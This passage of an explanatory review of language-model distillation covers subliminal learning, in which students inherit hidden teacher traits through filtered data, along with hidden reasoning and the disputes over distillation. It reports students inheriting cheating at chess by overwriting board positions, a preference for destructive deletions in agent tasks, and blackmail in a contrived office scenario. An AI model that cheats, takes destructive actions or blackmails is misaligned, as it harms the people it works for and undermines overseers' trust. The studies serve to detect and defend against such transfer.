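So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear. If the models start from different weights, they respond to changes differently and the argument no longer holds.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, does not cause the effect, contrary to what Nief and colleagues concluded after finding it only with LoRA. With 25,800 examples, a student that updated all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 examples, the preference passed strongly either way. Data that looks safe in one training run can therefore still pass on the preference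 in another.

The result also depends on whether the test includes the opening instruction used in training. Nief and colleagues trained one student with its usual instruction, and it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with that instruction. Without it, the student named the wolf in only 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

Subliminal learning can transmit cheating as well as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated at a chess task, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. They trained students on lists of numbers from this teacher, using its probabilities for each token. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating bias.

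### Must the two models start out the same?

Hidden inheritance is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model. Cloud and colleagues passed a love of owls between copies of GPT-4.1, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found that skill at counting letters passed between copies of a Qwen model, but not from Qwen to NVIDIA's Nemotron.

A preference can sometimes pass even when the teacher and student don't share a starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number lists and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any control student did. Among students with the same starting model as the teacher, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different architectures, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Much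 of the signal was also simple. In one family of models, artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher scored every possible next token, including animal names. In one pairing of different-sized models, removing those names from the scoring eliminated almost all of the transfer. The text in that case was clean, but the scores still promoted bears fairly directly.

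On-policy distillation can also transmit harmful behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers on medicine or sport, then distilled them into students that started from the same model, using only harmless questions. Removing the students' harmful answers before each update did not reduce the transfer.

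Most of the search students described earlier are smaller than their teachers, so they cannot share their teachers' starting weights. A teacher and student do share starting weights when a developer specializes one copy of a model and then distils it into another copy.

### An agent that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent that uses tools can pass unwanted behaviour to a student through training data that doesn't show it. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or producing reports.

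A keyword filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "wipe". The student, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the remaining plans. It was then tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could destroy something or choose a milder action such as archiving.

Two control teachers helped distinguish a tendency to delete from the general effects of this training. One was trained on random harmless tasks. The other was trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

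Dang and colleagues used four settings. In the first, the agent wrote a single plan and nothing ran. In another, it had up to eight turns, its tool calls took effect, and it could investigate before acting. The table gives results for those two:

| Agent | Single plan: destructive action first | Several turns: destructive action first | Several turns: something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
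| Untrained model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the single-plan result does not come from the teacher's preference, since even the random-task teacher's student became more destructive. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and their students learned to do the same. When the agents could look around before acting, that effect nearly vanished, but the deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive action first 20 points more often than the reversible-action teacher's student.

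The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs in the single-plan setting gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The amount of training data also differed, because the filter left only 64, 245 and 127 plans from the deleting teacher in the three runs, but at least 397 from each control teacher.

The other two settings provide weaker evidence. In one, the agent again produced a single plan without executing it, and the measure was whether its first choice for changing file permissions was the command `chmod`. The 8-billion-parameter student chose `chmod` first in 30% of cases, up from 5% before training. Students of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter teacher showed little or no change. The test had only 20 tasks. The last setting used the command-line test TerminalBench. The student changed permissions in 26 tasks, and in 2 of them its first permission command gave everyone full access. The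 untrained model's first permission command never did this. Dang and colleagues accept that the difference could be due to chance.

After a Qwen student was trained on the Llama teacher's plans, its rate of destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This is weak evidence of transfer between model families, because the random-task control alone raised Llama's rate by 15 points, and there was no such control for Qwen.

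### How hidden was it?

A keyword filter is a weak check because it finds forbidden words but not the choices behind a plan. Dang and colleagues therefore had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. This second check removed one of the 1,200 plans, which contained a call to `purge_records()` that the filter had missed, but transfer to the student did not fall. If obviously destructive content missed by the filter had caused the transfer, the second check should have reduced it.

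The plans may still contain a subtler signal. A simple classifier could usually distinguish the deleting teacher's plans from the reversible-action teacher's by their wording alone. The visible actions don't explain the result, since the deleting teacher's remaining plans were milder than the other teacher's. Alternatively, the filter itself may have created a pattern by removing some kinds of task more than others. Larger students also became more destructive when the filter removed little, which counts against this explanation, but those tests had no control students.

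Despite the learned preference, when the instructions forbade destruction, students made destructive choices in only 0% to 3% of trials in almost every configuration. The main risk is in tasks where the instructions leave the choice open.

### Students that did not inherit censorship

The strongest contrary result comes from CTGT, a company that promotes its own finance models in the same article. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. To measure censorship, they paired questions on subjects sensitive in China with similar questions about other countries, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from different American companies scored the answers.

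On 76 political pairs, the teacher's answers about China were 45.5 points more censored than its other answers. The student's gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards, which is not a meaningful change. The student also improved at finance.

CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that such models are safe to use, but it published the questions, scoring instructions and models, so others can check the result. A more serious limitation is that a copy of gpt-oss trained on its own corrected reasoning did just as well at finance. The student may have learned little from DeepSeek that it could not have learned from its own reasoning, which would make the absence of censorship less surprising.

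*R1dacted* provides independent evidence for the same view. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. On 10,030 questions that R1 censored, these students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of their answers. It is unclear how many censored answers their training data contained.

Censorship did pass between model families in an informal experiment, *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Arthur Conmy, 2026). A Qwen teacher answered 20,000 varied questions, of which a classifier flagged only four as sensitive in China. Conmy removed those four and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest. In a test on sensitive Chinese subjects, the student denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before training.

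The range of the training questions is a likely reason for the different results. A teacher's politics have far fewer chances to show in answers to financial problems than in answers to varied questions. Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern with their harmful teachers. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' answers to varied questions gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time. Students fine-tuned on answers to mathematics problems did so 25.6% of the time, despite having more than six times as many examples. The untrained model did so 6.7% of the time.

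Conmy's student was also much smaller than CTGT's and had no earlier training as an assistant, so it may have been easier to influence. Training gpt-oss-120b on DeepSeek's answers to varied questions would show which difference matters more.

### What filtering can promise

Filtering out examples of an unwanted behaviour can stop the student from copying them, but the student may still pick up the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filtering "frequently works surprisingly poorly". Transfer between model families often seems to come from subtle clues in ordinary text. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work on one such case found clues that people and language models could often identify by reading the data. A better filter might catch some of these, but only if the developer knew what to look for.

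Replacing a teacher's answers can work better than deleting them. Conmy trained a Nemotron model on answers from Google's Gemma 4, which resorts to blackmail in nearly every run of a contrived office scenario. The student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of training questions that involved role-play made no difference, but keeping those questions and replacing Gemma's answers with another model's cut the rate to 8.7%. In the censorship experiment, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers cut the student's false denials to about 5%.

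### Nobody seems to have tested search traces

None of these hidden-inheritance experiments used search traces. There seems to be no published test of whether a search student inherits its teacher's preference for certain sources, or a shortcut that a filter has removed from the training traces. The deletion study is the closest, but a preference for certain sources could be harder to notice than a deleted file, because the student's answers might still be correct.

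A developer could test this by training a teacher to favour one website, then removing every trace in which it opens or mentions that site. A student trained on the remaining traces would then choose between search results from that site and another with the same facts. For the lighthouse question, both pages might say that Ada Thornbury grew up in Port Ellery, so only the choice of page would reveal a preference. The developer should vary the order of the results and train a second student on traces from a teacher with the same style but no preference. Several training runs would be essential because the deletion results varied so much.

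## What can be distilled when the teacher hides its reasoning?

A test like that needs a teacher whose weights the developer can change. The strongest models are usually closed, meaning the company that runs them accepts requests over the internet but keeps the weights private. These companies also tend to hide most of what a model writes before it acts or answers.

Suppose a closed model works on the Marrick Point question using a search tool that the developer runs. At the first step, the model's interface returns an action, the search for "Marrick Point lighthouse designer", and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, such as "Identifying the designer first". The developer's software runs the search, so it has all the evidence. At the end, the interface returns the answer, but it withholds the full thoughts and the model's token probabilities.

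A developer needs the teacher's full thoughts to fine-tune a student on complete traces, and its token probabilities to use on-policy distillation or any other loss that compares the two models token by token. Outcome filtering, which needs only the answer, still works without either, as does DAgger, which uses only the teacher's actions. Another model can write the missing thoughts, as in WebSailor, but those thoughts may not match the teacher's reasons.

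### Leaving the thoughts empty

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, train the student on the teacher's actions and leave the space for reasoning empty. In simplified form, the loss is

L = − Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | cᵢ, ∅) + λD

Here aᵢ is the teacher's action at step i, cᵢ is the question with all earlier actions and evidence, and ∅ is the empty reasoning block. D measures how far the student's predictions on text it wrote itself have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The loss excludes the empty block, so training does not teach the student to skip thinking.

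A second version adds a short summary of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block. Summaries for an open teacher condense its full thoughts, while those for a closed teacher are the ones its interface returns.

The main test was AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The researchers also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. The students were Qwen3 models, and the table gives the share of tasks they completed:

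| Test | Student | Teacher | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 4 billion | Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| AppWorld | 32 billion | Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 12% | 25% | |
| AppWorld | 4 billion | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 7% | | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 billion | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 3% | | 28% |

With the open teacher, actions alone produced about two fifths of the small student's gain on AppWorld, and the summaries added the rest. The same student learned more from GPT-5.6 Luna than from the open teacher when summaries were included. Luna's traces may be better examples, or Luna may have completed more tasks and so provided more traces.

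### Why the student can still think

When the trained student is in use, it writes thoughts again, although its training examples had none. It reasons in its own style but acts more like the teacher, which Kopiczko and colleagues call cross-format transfer and describe as surprising. This transfer was not guaranteed, because a habit can stay tied to the format in which a model learned it. For example, the preference for wolves mostly appeared when the test included the training instruction.

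A likely explanation starts from the two parts of each step. The probability that the student writes thought r and then takes action a is

p(r, a | c) = p(r | c) × p(a | c, r)

Training raises the probability of the teacher's action after an empty block, p(a | c, ∅). The same weights compute p(a | c, r), so a good action usually becomes more probable after a thought as well. The drift penalty keeps the student's own way of thinking, p(r | c), close to what it was. In the lighthouse example, the student would learn from the teacher's actions to search for the designer before the home town, and could still work out that order in its own words.

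Training on traces without thoughts helped Lù and Reddy's web agents only a little, perhaps because those agents also learned to skip thinking. *Muted Distillation* (2026) applies an idea similar to Kopiczko and colleagues' to on-policy distillation. It hides the student's thoughts from the teacher and trains the student only on what follows them.

AppWorld and SWE-bench don't test web search, where a student trained on a closed teacher's queries could still learn to guess. But a developer can check those queries for unsupported names without seeing the teacher's thoughts.

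### Turning a search into a record

In *From Proprietary to Open-Source*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed Multi-Agent Protocol Distillation (MAPD), a method specifically for search. They argue that a small student trained on a closed model's prose picks up its wordiness and mannerisms instead of its way of solving problems, so they reduce each of the teacher's searches to a structured record.

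A team of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, does the searching. One agent splits the question into at most four parts. Others make up to three queries each in a stored copy of Wikipedia and condense what they find. If the team's answer does not match the reference answer, a repair agent that knows the correct answer works out what went wrong and orders more searches. A final agent fills in the record, which for the lighthouse question might look like this:

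| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task type | Multi-hop |
| Reasoning plan | 1. Search for the Marrick Point lighthouse to find its designer. 2. Search for that designer's childhood to find the town. |
| Grounding facts | "The engineer Ada Thornbury designed it." "She grew up in Port Ellery, where her father piloted ships." |
| Partial findings | (only for failed searches) |
| Answer | Port Ellery |
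| Answer supported by the facts? | Yes |

The plan must not mention anything that the team learned later, so it uses "that designer" instead of Thornbury's name. The facts must be word-for-word extracts from the retrieved passages. If the search fails, the record gives no answer and lists what the team established. Some of these failures are only differences in wording. In one example, the team had linked two archaeological sites to the "Havana Hopewell culture", but the reference answer was "Hopewell tradition".

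Software then checks the format, the answer, the extracts and whether the plan reveals anything it shouldn't. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, 25,584 of 25,600 records passed, at a total cost of about $1,454.

During training, the student makes eight attempts at each question without access to the record. It learns from them in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards exact-match answers, and a copy of the student that can read the record scores each token. The combined loss is

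L = L_RL + λ KL(p(· | c) ‖ p(· | c, z))

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, c is the student's context, z is the record and λ is normally 0.05. Because the copy has the same vocabulary as the student and the developer can read its probabilities, the closed teacher only has to provide text.

The table compares MAPD with reinforcement learning alone and with SDAR, the strongest rival tested, which also adds token-by-token guidance but uses no closed model. The scores are exact match, in percent, for Qwen3 students:

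| Question set | 1.7B, RL only | 1.7B, SDAR | 1.7B, MAPD | 4B, RL only | 4B, SDAR | 4B, MAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.9 | 43.4 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | 54.6 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| PopQA | 43.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 43.5 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| HotpotQA | 29.8 | 37.0 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.5 | 34.3 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
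| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Bamboogle | 22.4 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Average | 31.6 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 44.4 |

MAPD scored highest on every set, but its average lead over SDAR was only 1.8 points for the smaller student and 1.4 for the larger, and each result comes from a single training run. The lead also depends on λ. With λ set to 0.01 and 0.10, the larger student averaged 42.0% and 42.2%, slightly below SDAR. So the closed teacher added little to what a developer could achieve without one.

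The format of the teacher's material made a bigger difference. Liu and colleagues kept the training method and changed what the student's copy could read:

| What the copy reads | 1.7B average | 4B average |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own successful attempts | 30.5% | 38.3% |
| Prose trace from one closed model | 30.1% | 37.3% |
| Prose trace from the team | 29.2% | 36.1% |
| Record from one closed model | 37.1% | 42.9% |
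| Record from the team | 39.4% | 44.4% |

Prose from the closed teacher gave slightly worse results than using no closed teacher, while records from a single model scored 7.0 and 5.6 points higher than that model's prose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to style, but records are also shorter than traces, leave out dead ends and have passed several checks. Rewriting the records in the teacher's usual prose style, without changing their content, would show how much style matters.

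Too much guidance from the record caused a different problem. With λ at 0.10, the larger student's responses shrank from about 135 tokens to 42, and its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 45.7% to 38.4%. Sun and colleagues had found that a teacher that knows a fact may discourage searching for it, but this student used all three of its allowed searches every time. It hardly reasoned about the results, perhaps because the plan in each record consists mostly of instructions to search.

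### Is the full reasoning worth more than a summary?

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a statement of November 20, 2026, describes an experiment on this question. A model of about the same level as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on the summaries that customers can see, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below, from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), are for two cybersecurity tests with the largest token budget, about 520,000:

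| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the exact reasoning was clearly better here, but not at every token budget. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on the exact reasoning.

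OpenAI measured how much a student loses when it learns from summaries instead of the exact reasoning. That loss is compatible with the gains in *CoT-Proxy*, where a student rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld without the exact reasoning, because the student might have done better still with Luna's full thoughts.

How the student uses the summaries may matter too. A student that learns to write summaries instead of full reasoning will probably think briefly, which helps when the token budget is small but hurts when it is large. This pattern would fit the reversal in OpenAI's results. Kopiczko and colleagues put the summaries after the reasoning block, so their student can still think at length.

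OpenAI's result also conflicts less with MAPD than it appears to. OpenAI's student trained directly on exact reasoning. In MAPD, the prose that failed was a closed model's visible text, and a copy of the student received it as input only while scoring.

How much hiding the reasoning hurts the student also depends on the task. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that removing the teacher's reasoning cut students' mathematics scores from 67.8% to 31.4% but had no effect on writing code. The effect on search is probably somewhere in between. In the lighthouse trace, the two queries show most of the plan. On a BrowseComp question, however, the teacher may rule out several candidates in its thoughts and search only for the one that remains, so its actions would not show why it rejected the others. None of these studies compares full thoughts with summaries for search.

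OpenAI has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It sells access to the models whose reasoning it hides, and a rival that can copy them cheaply may take its customers. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act against distillation by Chinese companies. But OpenAI disclosed the small-budget result that weakens its case, and plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods. Researchers could check the general claim with an open teacher, whose full thoughts anyone can record and summarize.

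### The dispute over permission

Distilling a closed model may also break its provider's rules. The usage policies that OpenAI introduced on November 20 forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to create, grade or select training data for a competing model, according to 日本時事新聞. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models in breach of such terms. Some groups have also tried to extract the hidden reasoning itself, including in a campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The usual defence is that distillation is a standard technique. The three agencies call it legitimate and useful, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a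 cost-effective way to pass skills from one model to another. The disagreement is therefore mainly about consent and scale. Whether training a small search agent this way breaks the rules depends largely on whether the provider would regard the agent as a competitor.
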